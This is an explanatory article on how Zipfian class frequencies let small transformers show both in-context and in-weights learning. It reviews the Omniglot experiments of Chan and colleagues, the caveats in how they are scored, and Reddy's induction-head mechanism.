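# Zipfian class frequencies and the coexistence of in-context and in-weights learning

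## What are in-context learning, in-weights learning and a Zipfian class distribution?

In-context learning and in-weights learning are two ways a neural network can label an item. With in-weights learning, the network uses an association between item and label that training stored in its weights, which are numbers that stay fixed once training ends. With in-context learning, it takes the label from labelled examples in its current input, without changing any weights. In-weights learning is roughly like naming a Greek letter because you learned the alphabet at school, while in-context learning is roughly like looking the letter up in a key at the top of the page.

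Much of the research on in-context and in-weights learning uses small transformers and artificial data, which lets experimenters control exactly what the network sees and how often. For example, they can vary how evenly the data is spread over classes (categories of items that share a label, such as one handwritten character). A small transformer usually ends up relying on one kind of learning when all classes are equally frequent, but it can show both when class frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution, with a few very common classes and many rare ones.

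A transformer is the type of network used in today's large language models. It turns each element of an input sequence into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. The network computes a vector q_i from position i and a vector k_j from each position j up to and including i. Position j then gets a weight proportional to exp(q_i·k_j/√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector, and the weights sum to one. Position i receives the weighted average of a third set of vectors that carry content, so a close match between q_i and k_j means that most of the new information at i comes from j. (q_i is usually called a "query vector", which is different from the query item below.) Standard transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

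### One training sequence and two tests

The usual task comes from Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They built it from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from various alphabets, each in 20 people's handwriting. A sequence has eight image-label pairs, which make up the context, and then one last image, the query, whose label the network must predict. Each character keeps the same label throughout training. Suppose that γ always has the label 41, δ has 7, θ has 19 and λ has 88. The three kinds of sequence then look like this:

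| Sequence | Context | Query | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | γ 41, δ 7, γ 41, θ 19, δ 7, γ 41, δ 7, λ 88 | γ | 41 |
| In-context test | ж 1, щ 0, щ 0, ж 1, ж 1, щ 0, ж 1, щ 0 | ж | 1 |
| In-weights test | δ 7, θ 19, λ 88, π 5, σ 62, ψ 30, ω 14, φ 71 | γ | 41 |

A network can label γ correctly in a training sequence by recalling a memorised label, without using the context. It can also find an earlier γ in the sequence and copy the label beside it, even if it has memorised nothing about γ. The tests are needed because accuracy on training sequences doesn't show which method the network used.

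In the in-context test, ж and щ are held-out classes, meaning they never appear in training. The labels 0 and 1 are randomly assigned to them in each sequence, so the weights cannot determine which label is correct. Copying still works because the rule depends only on the relation between items. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, describe this as a symmetry: if u replaces every a and v replaces every b, the mechanism that completed "a b … a" with b will complete "u v … u" with v. In the in-weights test, none of the eight context pairs comes from the query's class, so a copied label is always wrong and the model can get the correct label, 41, only from the association stored in its weights.

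Guessing gives different accuracies on the two tests, so their scores can't be compared directly. The in-context score is based only on the network's outputs for the labels 0 and 1, so guessing gets half of the answers right. On the in-weights test with 1,600 classes, guessing gets about one in 1,600 right. An accuracy of 55% would therefore be poor on the in-context test but very good on the in-weights test.

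Because both strategies succeed in training, Chan and colleagues treat the scores as showing a bias towards one strategy and regard neither as the correct one. A low in-weights score can understate what a network has stored. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks only on sequences whose context contained the query's class. Accuracy on training sequences was 100%, but the in-weights score rose very slowly, which they attribute to the test sequences being unlike any in training. They add that the two kinds of learning are often hard to separate cleanly. In-context learning can depend partly on information in the weights, and what looks like recall may be a crude form of copying.

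Researchers usually connect in-context copying with the induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier match to the current item and copies what followed it. In the training sequence above, it would match the final γ to an earlier γ and output 41.

### Burstiness and within-class variation

The training sequence in the table is bursty, meaning its context contains examples of the query's class. The word comes from the study of natural data, where items tend to cluster in time. In *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, Clerkin and Smith (2022) give the example that people are more likely to talk about bowls at breakfast than in the park. They recorded 87 mealtimes of 14 infants and tracked 40 object categories. On average, a category's name came up in only 7% of mealtimes, but at a meal where both the name and the object occurred, the infant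 heard the name 3.4 times.

In the bursty sequences of Chan and colleagues, the query's class appears three times in the context. A second class also appears three times, so that the network can't succeed by outputting the most frequent label. In their non-bursty sequences, the pairs are drawn at random. With 1,600 equally frequent classes, the query's class appears in the context of only about one in 200 such sequences, so copying a label from the context is nearly useless. The proportion of bursty sequences thus determines how often the context can help.

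Within-class variation is how much the items of one class differ from each other. It is lowest when a class is a single image, repeated exactly. Full Omniglot classes vary more, because 20 people wrote each character. Everyday experience has plenty of this variation even when it includes few objects. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) found that, at mealtimes, one object supplied 48% of an infant's views of its category on average. But the views of that one cup or spoon sometimes differed greatly, because the angle, lighting and surroundings changed. Variation makes both in-weights and in-context learning harder, because a memorised label must cover images that weren't in the training data, and a match in the context is no longer exact.

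### What the exponent does

Zipf's law says that the class of frequency rank r has probability p(r) proportional to 1/r^α. The exponent α sets the skew. To get actual probabilities, one divides each 1/r^α by the sum of these terms over all classes. For 12,800 classes, the number that Chan and colleagues used for their skewed data, the arithmetic comes out as follows:

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
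| Share of the most common class | 0.008% | 10% | 61% |
| Share of the ten most common classes | 0.08% | 29% | 94% |
| Share of all classes beyond rank 1,000 | 92% | 25% | 0.06% |
| The class at rank 1,000 appears once in | 12,800 draws | 10,000 draws | 1.6 million draws |

The third row is the tail mass, the share of training queries that come from classes below a given rank (here rank 1,000).

An exponent of 1 is a special case because each tenfold step down the ranking carries about the same amount of data: the top ten classes hold 29%, and ranks 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and 1,001 to 10,000 hold about 23% each. The data therefore include some classes that recur constantly and many examples from classes that hardly recur. With an exponent of 2, there are still 11,800 classes beyond rank 1,000, but they almost never appear in the data.

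At α = 1, the class at rank 1,000 is slightly more frequent than it would be with no skew. Classes beyond about rank 1,276, which make up 90% of the total, are rarer than they would be with no skew. The last class appears once in about 128,000 draws, a tenth as often as it would with no skew.

### How well the law fits language and everyday life

Word frequencies are the classic example of a Zipfian distribution. According to *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*, 0.3% of English word types make up half of all the words people use. (With 12,800 classes and α = 1, 0.7% of the classes, or about 85, make up half of all occurrences.) *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014), a review, puts the exponent for words at about 1 and reports that word frequencies roughly follow this distribution in all languages, even Meroitic, an extinct and still untranslated language.

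The fit is only approximate, and Piantadosi prefers the term "near-Zipfian". Part of the apparent regularity comes from a flaw in the usual method, which takes a word's rank and its frequency from the same text. If all words were equally probable, some would still appear more often by chance, and sorting them by frequency would produce a falling curve. Piantadosi split a corpus of American English in two and took ranks from one half and frequencies from the other. Most of the pattern remained, but the data deviated from the fitted curve in ways that chance does not explain, even among the 25 most frequent words.

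The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot improved the law's fit for the most common words by replacing 1/r^α with 1/(r + β)^α, with β around 2.7. At α = 1, this correction reduces the ratio between the frequencies of the top two words from 2 to 1.27. With 12,800 classes, it would cut the share of the top ten from 29% to 17%, so an artificial data set that follows the plain law is more concentrated in its most common classes than language is in its most common words.

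Word frequencies also deviate from the plain law at the rare end. Bellina and Servedio (2025), in *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics*, found in a large database of word counts that the exponent stays near 1 up to a rank of roughly 8,000, then rises to about 2 in English and several other languages (about 1.5 in German, which forms long compound words). For 12,800 classes this hardly matters, because ranks beyond 8,000 hold under 5% of the data. But in a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words, the rarest words together make up much less of the text than the plain law predicts.

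Single texts test Zipf's law more strictly than pooled corpora do. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 English texts, and one version passed a statistical test on more than 40% of them. Exponents also vary, and Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, give a usual range of 0.6 to 1.5 for language. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common would make up 4% of the data at an exponent of 0.6 and 77% at 1.5. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a Zipfian data set belongs to its most common classes without knowing the exponent.

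The distribution of objects that infants see is also skewed. *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2026) analysed 868 hours of video from cameras that 31 children wore at home. A few categories, such as cups and chairs, dominated the view, and most appeared rarely. An automatic detector counted the objects. *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects in a large corpus* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2025) checked the detector on 100 frames of the same footage and found that about 71% of its detections were right on average. The broad skew should hold despite these errors, but the measured frequencies of rare categories may be inaccurate.

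Kaplan and Yu (2025), in *Near-Zipfian Distribution is Prevalent in Infant Input*, tracked where young children looked while playing with a parent in a room with 27 toys. A near-Zipfian curve closely fitted each child's looking, with an average correlation of 0.98, so the skew isn't a by-product of pooling many children. But a high correlation is weak evidence about the exponent. Linders and Louwerse made up a corpus of ten word types, with frequencies in a few crude steps, and Zipf's law explained 98% of its variance with an exponent of 2.13, well outside the range for language. The infant studies therefore support a skewed distribution with a tail, but don't show that the exponent is 1.

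### Why the question arose

Large language models have both abilities, since they can state facts from their training data and pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. The second ability was a surprise when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 showed it in 2020, because nobody had designed the training to produce it. In earlier work on learning from a few examples, researchers had typically reshuffled the labels in every training sequence, so that only the context could supply the answer. In ordinary text, by contrast, most words keep roughly the same meaning from one document to the next, so a network could in principle just memorise those meanings.

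Chan and colleagues suspected that the statistics of language were responsible. In their first controlled experiments, which used equally frequent classes, changes to the data that strengthened in-context learning weakened in-weights learning. None of the small transformers kept both, although language models routinely do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) still treat this conflict as the problem to solve in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, and propose a changed architecture to get around it.

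Unlike words, the classes in those first experiments were all equally common. Chan and colleagues reasoned that a skewed distribution might lead a network to learn both strategies. Common classes recur often enough for the network to store their labels in its weights. Rare classes don't, but in natural data a rare item that appears once is likely to appear again soon, and the network can then get its label from the context.

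## Does training on Zipfian data give one transformer both abilities?

To test this reasoning, Chan and colleagues changed only how often each class appeared in their task. At a Zipf exponent of 1, a single network did well on both the in-context and in-weights tests. However, its stored knowledge seemed to cover only the most common classes, and it often gave a label from outside the context when only the context could supply the answer.

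### The network and its training

A small image network (a ResNet) converts each image in a sequence into a vector of 64 numbers, and a lookup table does the same for each label. These vectors pass through 12 transformer layers. The whole network has about 830,000 weights, far fewer than a typical language model.

Training adjusts all of these weights, including those of the image network, to reduce the loss −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the transformer assigns to the query's correct label y. The loss is computed only on the query, not on the labels in the context. In most of the experiments, 90% of the sequences were bursty.

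Each run lasted 500,000 steps. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings, then trained for longer, using 32 sequences per step. At that rate, 500,000 steps contain 16 million sequences. If all classes are equally frequent, each class is the query about 10,000 times with 1,600 classes and 1,250 times with 12,800.

Increasing the number of classes from 1,600 to 12,800 lowers chance accuracy on the in-weights test from one in 1,600 to one in 12,800 (0.008%), but chance accuracy on the in-context test stays at one half.

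### The trade-off with equally frequent classes

Before introducing any skew, Chan and colleagues changed other properties of the data one at a time. Raising the proportion of bursty sequences improved in-context accuracy and lowered in-weights accuracy. Part of the in-weights drop may come from the design of the test. Singh and colleagues point out that a non-bursty training sequence has the same form as an in-weights test sequence, because the query's class is almost always missing from the context. A network that sees fewer bursty sequences therefore gets more practice at recalling labels under the test's conditions.

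In another experiment, each class had several possible labels, and each sequence used one of them, picked at random, throughout. This imitates ambiguous words, since a text about rivers will usually use "bank" in the same sense throughout. The more labels each class had, the better the network did on the in-context test. Memorising becomes less useful here because, if a class has five equally likely labels, a network that has memorised all five still gets only one in five right by recall, while a bursty context shows which one applies.

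Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that more variation within classes tended to improve in-context learning and weaken in-weights learning. They began with classes of a single image, then added new random noise to the pixels each time the image appeared, and finally used the full Omniglot classes. Variation makes matching harder, but in-context learning still improved, apparently because variation hampered memorising even more. This benefit seems to have a limit, since in-context accuracy peaked at a lower level when Singh and colleagues raised the number of images per class from 20 to 160.

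Increasing the number of classes had the same kind of effect as burstiness. In all these experiments, in-context accuracy was only slightly higher on training classes than on held-out classes. The networks had therefore learned to copy labels for characters in general, including ones they had not seen before.

The number of layers also affects the balance, but not consistently. Chen and colleagues found that a 12-layer transformer was better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning than a 4-layer one. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to the opposite for networks trained only on bursty sequences. A network that grew from 4 layers to 12 during training, by copying its existing layers, kept more in-context learning and acquired less in-weights learning than one that had 12 layers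 from the start. Its scores were similar to those of an ordinary 4-layer network.

The image network also affects the balance between the two abilities. When Chen and colleagues increased its output from 64 numbers to 512 (compressed back to 64 for the transformer), in-context learning nearly disappeared and in-weights learning became much stronger. They suspect that a sufficiently detailed description of the query makes the context unnecessary. Any exponent that balances the two abilities is therefore likely to be specific to a particular network and training set-up, as Chan and colleagues caution.

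### Results with Zipfian frequencies

A long tail requires more classes than Omniglot has, so Chan and colleagues made eight versions of each character by rotating and mirroring it, and treated each version as a separate class. This gave them 12,800 training classes, and they made sure that no held-out character was a rotated or mirrored training character. However, all eight versions of a symmetrical character such as O look alike but have different labels. A model can't tell these versions apart by memorising, which in itself favours copying from the context.

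They trained networks on these classes with exponents that included 0, 1 and 3. As before, 90% of the sequences were bursty. Each exponent had three runs, which differed in their random starting point, and the reported accuracy is the average over steps 400,000 to 500,000. The in-weights test covered the ten most common classes and the other 12,790 classes separately. Chan and colleagues call the 12,790 classes "rare". They plot the accuracies as bars and describe them in words, as this table does:

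| Exponent | In-context test, held-out classes | In-weights test, ten most common classes | In-weights test, all other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | No learning | Chance |
| 1 | High | High | Chance |
| 3 | Ability lost | Lower than at moderate skew | Chance |

At an exponent of 0, all classes are equally frequent, including the "ten most common", so the first row is another example of a network with only in-context learning. Chan and colleagues call the exponent of 1, which is close to that of word frequencies, a "sweet spot".

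In-weights accuracy may have fallen at an exponent of 3 because the data is then so concentrated in three classes that the other seven "common" classes rarely appear. The top three make up 97% of the data (about 83%, 10% and 3%), and the other seven share most of what remains. The tenth class is the query only once in about 1,200 sequences, compared with once in 100 at α = 1. If the test gives all ten classes equal weight, a network can get nearly everything right on its own training data and still do badly on this test.

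### What the in-weights scores can show

Chan and colleagues conclude that their networks never memorised rare classes. This conclusion is slightly stronger than their test supports, because the rare group includes classes with very different frequencies. At α = 1, the class at rank 11 is the query in about 145,000 of the 16 million sequences, compared with about 125 for the class at rank 12,800.

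Chan and colleagues describe their in-weights test as drawing classes uniformly. If so, classes ranked 11 to 100 make up only 0.7% of the queries in the rare test. A network that had perfectly memorised all 90 of those classes, and no rarer ones, would score about 0.7%, which is hard to distinguish from zero on a bar chart. But the network can't have memorised every class down to rank 1,000, or it would have scored nearly 8%.

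A score at chance is expected for most of the tail, because these classes are even rarer than they would be without skew, and the network trained without skew showed no in-weights learning.

One in 12,800 is too low a baseline for the score on the ten common classes. With skewed data, a network can learn which labels are common without learning to recognise any characters. If it then always gives one of the ten most common labels, it gets about 10% right.

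The network could score even higher by elimination. In Google DeepMind's code for the experiments, *Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, the in-weights test sequences can consist entirely of common classes. Eight of the ten common classes then appear in the context, and the query must belong to one of the other two, so guessing between those two is right half of the time. There's no sign that the network did this, and the bursty sequences in training rewarded the opposite behaviour, giving a label that does appear in the context. Still, only a score well above 50% would show beyond doubt that the network recognised the characters.

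In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of stored knowledge that the in-weights test does not detect. They trained a two-layer transformer on 12,800 equally frequent classes. Their sequences were shorter, with two image-label pairs before the query, and one pair always came from the query's class. The network barely rose above chance on the in-weights test.

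They then changed the test by placing the correct label in the context beside the wrong image. For example, if γ had the label 41 in training, the query is γ and 41 appears in the context next to a different character. The context contains no earlier γ whose label the network could copy. By the end of training, the network still picked the correct label over the other label in the context 98.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It had clearly stored the links between characters and their labels, but could use them only when the correct label was in the context.

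This problem is probably less serious in the 2022 Zipf experiment, because 10% of the training sequences gave the network practice at recalling labels that weren't in the context. But chance accuracy on the rare classes could still mean either that the weights held no information about them or that the network couldn't retrieve it.

### How the scoring affects the in-context result

The in-context score depends only on how the network ranks the labels 0 and 1. Suppose the correct answer is 1, and the network gives a probability of 60% to label 57, 30% to label 1 and 10% to label 0. Its answer would be 57, but it would still be scored as correct because 1 ranks above 0. Chan and colleagues chose this method so that chance would be the same in every condition. With this method, a network that picks one of the labels in the context at random also scores no better than chance.

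In an appendix, they scored the same networks over all possible labels. The α = 1 network did relatively worse by this measure because it was less likely to output labels from the context, but α = 1 was still the only exponent at which both abilities were significantly above chance. When shown a new character, the network often gave a label that did not appear in the sequence, so a reader who saw only the main result could easily be misled into thinking that it usually gave the right answer.

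Another complication is that the test labels, 0 and 1, were also the labels of the two most common training classes in the Zipf experiments. Chan and colleagues argue that this makes the test harder, if anything, because the network has to override strong associations between these labels and other images. Singh and colleagues tried other pairs of labels, such as 15 and 20, and found little difference. But they seem to have done this only with equally frequent classes, where 0 and 1 have no special status, so their result doesn't show whether the choice of labels matters for skewed data.

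When the score covers all labels, using common labels could also make the test easier by rewarding a habit of giving them. Each of the two labels is correct half of the time, so a network that always answered 0 would score 50% without any in-context learning, far above the nominal chance level of one in 12,800. Scoring only between the two labels avoids this problem, because chance is then 50%, but it doesn't show when the network would have preferred a label from outside the context.

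### Is the skew responsible?

The non-bursty 10% of training sequences do not explain the in-weights learning without the skew. Memorising helps on these sequences at any exponent, since their contexts seldom contain the answer. But the α = 0 network trained on the same proportion of them and learned nothing measurable in its weights.

The skew changes how much a network gains by memorising a few classes. If non-bursty queries follow the same distribution as the rest of the data, the ten most common classes account for a large share of them at α = 1 and almost none at α = 0.

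The loss function gives a rough idea of the gain from a single class. Without recognising the query, the best that a network can do on a non-bursty sequence is to give each label a probability equal to its frequency. If a class has frequency p, its queries then cost −log p each, and they come up a fraction p of the time. Memorising the class perfectly therefore saves up to −p log p per non-bursty sequence on average. For the tenth most common class at α = 1, this is roughly 60 times the saving from any class at α = 0. For the last class in the tail, it is about an eighth of the α = 0 saving. (These figures ignore the few non-bursty sequences whose context happens to contain the query's class.)

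Singh and colleagues provide better evidence that the skew matters. They compared Zipf exponents (α) using only bursty sequences, so copying would work on every training sequence. The network trained with α = 1 showed more in-weights learning than the one trained with α = 0, and it also showed in-context learning if training stopped early enough. With α = 2, in-context learning never appeared. So a network can start memorising even when it could, in principle, solve the whole training task from the context.

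Their in-weights scores aren't directly comparable with those of the 2022 experiment, however, because they drew test queries in the same skewed proportions as the training data. Common classes therefore dominated the test. A network that knew only the ten most common of 12,800 classes would score about 29% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2, so the score can rise with the exponent even if the network hasn't memorised any more classes.

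Chen and colleagues repeated the design with 90% bursty sequences. Their α = 0 network had some in-context learning and little in-weights learning, and their α = 2 network had high in-weights accuracy and almost no in-context learning. The α = 1 network had both abilities, but they call each "suboptimal".

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the networks' final-layer vectors for the query, using the ten most common classes. At α = 2, the vectors for each class formed their own cluster, but they hardly changed when the context gave the class a different label. At α = 0, the vectors shifted with the label in the context, but the classes weren't clearly separated. The α = 1 network fell between these extremes.

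Training time may explain part of the difference from the 2022 result. Chen and colleagues compare checkpoints up to 100,000 steps, a fifth of the length of the original runs. Singh and colleagues found that an exponent of 1 greatly delays the peak of in-context learning, so a network at 100,000 steps might still have been improving. Even so, the rerun suggests that the high scores at α = 1 depend on more than the exponent.

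### Having both abilities and choosing between them

In these experiments, coexistence means that one network has both abilities to a measurable degree, not that it reliably uses the right one. To choose reliably, a network might copy the label of a context image that matches the query, and otherwise recall the label from its weights. With good enough matching and memory, this rule would work on bursty and non-bursty sequences, and on both tests.

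The α = 1 network did not follow this rule consistently. Every sequence in the in-context test contains a match, so any answer other than 0 or 1 is wrong. Chan and colleagues infer that the network can process a sequence in both ways without settling which result to output. Perhaps it sometimes recalled the label of a training character that resembled the new one, but they report only how often it gave a label from the context, not which other labels it gave.

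This also explains how the network could do so well in the main result. Scoring only the labels 0 and 1 excludes almost all the labels the network might have recalled from training. The test then measures whether the network has picked up the right information from the context, which is easier than giving the right answer when recalled labels are also available as answers.

Making the two abilities disagree shows more directly which one prevails. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues did this by swapping two labels, so that γ appears in the context with 7 and δ with 41. If the query is γ, the answer 7 follows the context and 41 follows the training data. For a long stretch of training, their network had both in-context learning and stored associations, while its answers on the swapped sequences shifted from mostly following the context to mostly following the training data. Separate tests would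 have detected both abilities throughout, even as these answers changed.

In a similar test, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on 1,600 classes never followed the context on more than half of the swapped sequences, while networks trained on 12,800 classes did for a time. The classes in both of these studies were equally frequent. With Zipfian data, the outcome could differ between common and rare classes within the same network. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) found such a difference in a task about parts of speech, where networks often followed memory for frequent words and context for rare ones.

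## How does one network carry out both kinds of learning?

In a transformer, attention adds information from the context to the query's vector without erasing what was already there. The final layers can therefore receive both the description of the query itself, which they can link to a memorised label, and a label copied from the context. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, traced both routes in a network small enough to analyse in detail.

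### Reddy's task and network

Reddy replaced the handwritten characters with random points. Each class has a centre μ, a vector of 63 random numbers with a length close to 1. An item of that class is (μ + εη)/√(1 + ε²), where η is a fresh random vector of the same kind and ε sets the within-class variation. At the usual ε = 0.1, the dot product of two items from the same class is about 0.99. For items from different classes, its magnitude is typically about 0.1, so attention can easily find a match.

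The K classes share 32 labels, so with 1,024 classes each label belongs to about 32 of them. As in the 2022 task, there are eight item-label pairs before the query, and labels stay fixed. The main results come from training on bursty sequences only. With some non-bursty sequences in the mix, the network always ended up relying on in-weights learning, because copying can't solve those sequences and so can't bring the loss to zero. (The networks of Chan and colleagues had kept in-context learning when 10% of their sequences were non-bursty.)

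The in-context test uses new classes, each randomly assigned one of the 32 labels. The network must pick the right one from all 32, which is harder than the main 2022 test, where only the labels 0 and 1 counted.

The network has two attention layers with one head each (a head is one set of attention weights). A three-layer feed-forward classifier then turns the query's final vector into a probability for each label. There are no other feed-forward layers. Even this small network showed both in-context and in-weights learning at an exponent of 1, though its in-weights learning again covered only the common classes.

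### Copying a label, step by step

Consider the shortened sequence ж 5, щ 12, ж, where ж and щ are new classes and the last ж is the query. One position "attends to" another when it gives it a large attention weight. The induction head then needs four operations:

1. In the first layer, each label attends to the item just before it, using information about position. The label 5 attends to ж, and 12 attends to щ.
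2. The first layer writes the content of that item into the label's vector, in a separate set of directions that Reddy calls a buffer. The vector for 5 now also records that ж came before it.
3. In the second layer, the query's content matches the buffer of 5, which holds ж, but not the buffer of 12. The query therefore attends to 5.
4. The second layer adds the content of 5 to the query's vector, and the classifier outputs 5.

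The network needs two layers because the query must match a label's position. If the query attended to the earlier ж, it would receive another copy of ж and still have no label. The first layer therefore attaches each item to its label, so the query can match the item and retrieve the label. None of these steps depends on what ж is, so they also work for new classes.

### Recalling a label without the context

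Each attention layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector that reaches the classifier still includes the query's own content. For a familiar class such as γ, the classifier can learn that points near γ's centre have a certain label, whatever the context contains.

If 32 unrelated classes share a label, their points lie in 32 separate places, and no single straight boundary can divide them from the rest. Reddy found that the classifier needed at least three layers to get every class right.

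The same classifier also has to read the labels that attention copies. It uses one set of weights for both tasks, and these weights determine whether the network predicts the query's memorised label or the label in the context when the two differ.

### A slow phase and then a jump

To study how copying develops, Reddy added training sequences with new classes and random labels, which made in-context learning appear faster. In-context accuracy first crept up and then jumped to nearly 100%. Four "progress measures", averaged over 1,000 test sequences, show what changed inside the network:

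| Measure | When it rises |
|---|---|
| Probability that the network outputs a label from the context | Slow phase |
| Total attention from the query to the context labels (second layer) | Slow phase |
| Attention from each token to the one before it (first layer) | Jump |
| Attention from the query to the correct label (second layer) | Jump |

In the slow phase, the network learns to limit its predictions to the labels in the context. This raises its accuracy from one in 32 to one in eight, although it can't yet match items to labels. When accuracy then jumps, the two attention patterns that make up the induction head appear together.

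The same thing happens in a related task with five labels and only two pairs in the context. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy levelled off at about 50% before the jump. During this plateau, the network gave roughly equal weight to the two labels in the context.

### The two-parameter model

Measures can rise together without one causing another, so Reddy replaced the attention layers with formulas that had three adjustable parameters. The first, a, sets how strongly each token attends to the previous one. The second, b, sets how strongly the query attends to positions whose buffer matches it. The third sets how strongly the query attends to labels, whether or not they match.

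The jump still occurred when the third number was fixed at zero, so the extra attention to labels in the slow phase does not produce the induction head. With only a and b left, and a classifier trained as before, the model still reproduced every effect of the data seen in the full network, including both in-context and in-weights learning at a Zipf exponent of 1.

The name "two-parameter model" is slightly misleading, because the classifier also has tens of thousands of trainable weights, which do all the memorising. The model's success shows that an induction head and a classifier that can memorise are enough to explain the results. The full network may also use other mechanisms, but its attention patterns after the jump match those assumed in the model.

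### Why the jump is sudden

Reddy also derived a simplified loss that explains the slow phase and the jump. It uses a, b and a third parameter, c, which measures how well the classifier has learned to turn a label's vector into the corresponding answer. With eight context pairs and 32 labels, it is:

- loss = log(1 + 7e^(−z) + 24e^(−z′))
- z = c(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 16)
- z′ = ce^y/(e^y + 16)
- y = be^a/(e^a + 8)

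The context contains seven wrong labels, and 24 other labels are outside it. The correct label's score exceeds that of each wrong label in the context by z and that of each label outside it by z′. The value of y reflects how well the query picks out the correct label's position.

At the start, a, b and c are all zero and the loss is log 32, the value for a random guess among all labels. Changing a or b doesn't affect the loss yet, because the classifier can't use the labels that attention delivers. Raising c lowers the loss, but only by making the 24 labels outside the context less probable. During this slow phase, z is zero as long as y is zero, and the loss can't fall below log 8, the value for a random guess among the eight context labels.

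Once c has grown, raising b starts to reduce the loss, which makes it useful to raise a as well. The effects multiply, so b has to reach 27 to make y equal to 3 if a is 0, but only about 3.2 if a is 5. Raising y from 0 to 3 increases the share of the query's attention on the correct label from 6% to 56%. Reddy calls this structure "nested logits" (logits are the scores that an exponential function turns into attention weights or probabilities). The output of one such function feeds into the next, so small gains in each layer can combine to produce a sudden, large drop in the loss.

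The formula also predicts that learning will be less reliable if there are only as many labels as context pairs. The term for labels outside the context then disappears, and guessing among the context labels is no better than guessing among all labels, so nothing pushes c upward at the start. Reddy tested this in the simplified attention model with eight labels and eight pairs. Two of six runs learned to copy, and the other four slowly settled on a worse solution. The full network also failed to learn copying reliably here.

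The slow phase therefore seems to help the induction head form, but the two successful runs show that it isn't necessary. The slow phase may matter less in language models, because many of them use the same vectors to read and output tokens. Reddy notes that this could give the classifier a useful value of c from the start.

Two later studies support parts of this account. In 2024, Singh and colleagues held selected activations (the numbers passed between parts of the network) at fixed values throughout training, which tests causes more directly than progress measures do. They identified three components that develop gradually and whose interaction may produce the jump. One copies labels from the input to the output, roughly the skill that c represents.

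*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studied a different task, in which a network predicts the next state in a random sequence. The jump again depended on two parameters, one for attention to the previous position and one for matching. But here weak correlations in the data pushed both parameters in the right direction from the start. When the researchers removed one of these correlations, attention to the previous position developed more slowly. Induction heads may therefore start to form for different reasons in different tasks, even if the finished circuit is much the same.

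### Both abilities without a Zipfian distribution

Reddy also obtained both abilities with equally frequent classes. The training data had 256 ordinary classes with no within-class variation, but some sequences instead used new classes with random labels. The network could solve the sequences with new classes only by copying. Some of the ordinary sequences were non-bursty and required recall. The network had to learn both for the loss to reach zero, and it did so in every mixture that Reddy reports.

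Zipfian data can therefore lead to coexistence but isn't required for it. The result also shows that when such a network ends up with only one ability, limited capacity isn't necessarily the cause, at least with 256 classes.

In one respect, it is less surprising that a network learns both ways from the mixture than from a Zipfian distribution. The mixture's sequences closely resemble the two tests, so the network is trained on the skills the tests measure, whereas no sequence in a Zipfian data set with fixed labels strictly requires copying a label from the context.

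### Is attention needed?

The induction head depends on attention, so networks without attention might be unable to learn in context. In 2022, Chan and colleagues replaced their transformer with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a summary forward. They tried a simple recurrent network and an LSTM (a type with gates that control what it keeps), both with the same depth, layer width and number of parameters as the transformer. With 1,600 equally frequent classes and 90% bursty sequences, neither rose above chance on the in-context test in any run of a broad search over training settings. Both were also worse than the transformer at in-weights learning, so a stronger tendency to memorise doesn't explain the failure.

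Recurrent networks can learn in context, contrary to the conclusion of an earlier, smaller search. *Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) compared 13 architectures over 1,512 training runs on the same Omniglot task, varying the proportion of bursty sequences. On average, the recurrent networks relied much more on memorising. In their best runs, however, all three types learned in context when 90% or 100% of the sequences were bursty. Lee and colleagues attribute this to lucky training settings.

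LightConv, which combines nearby positions using weights that stay the same whatever the sequence contains, was the only architecture that never learned in context. Llama 2's transformer design and Hyena, which doesn't use standard attention, both showed a strong preference for in-context learning when just half of the sequences were bursty. GPT-2's transformer design did not, so architectures with attention also differ. Lee and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the way Llama 2 encodes position.

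Another recurrent network learned in context on a simpler task. In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (2024), Bryan Chan (not Stephanie Chan, who led the 2022 work), Chen and colleagues replaced their transformer with a one-layer GRU (a gated recurrent network) with 64 units. In-context learning appeared and disappeared under broadly the same conditions as in the transformer.

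But the default context in this task contained only one item-label pair, which came from the query's class 90% of the time. A network that always copied that label would be right on 90% of training sequences without comparing any items. Picking the right pair out of eight is a much harder test, so this result is weaker evidence than the best runs of Lee and colleagues.

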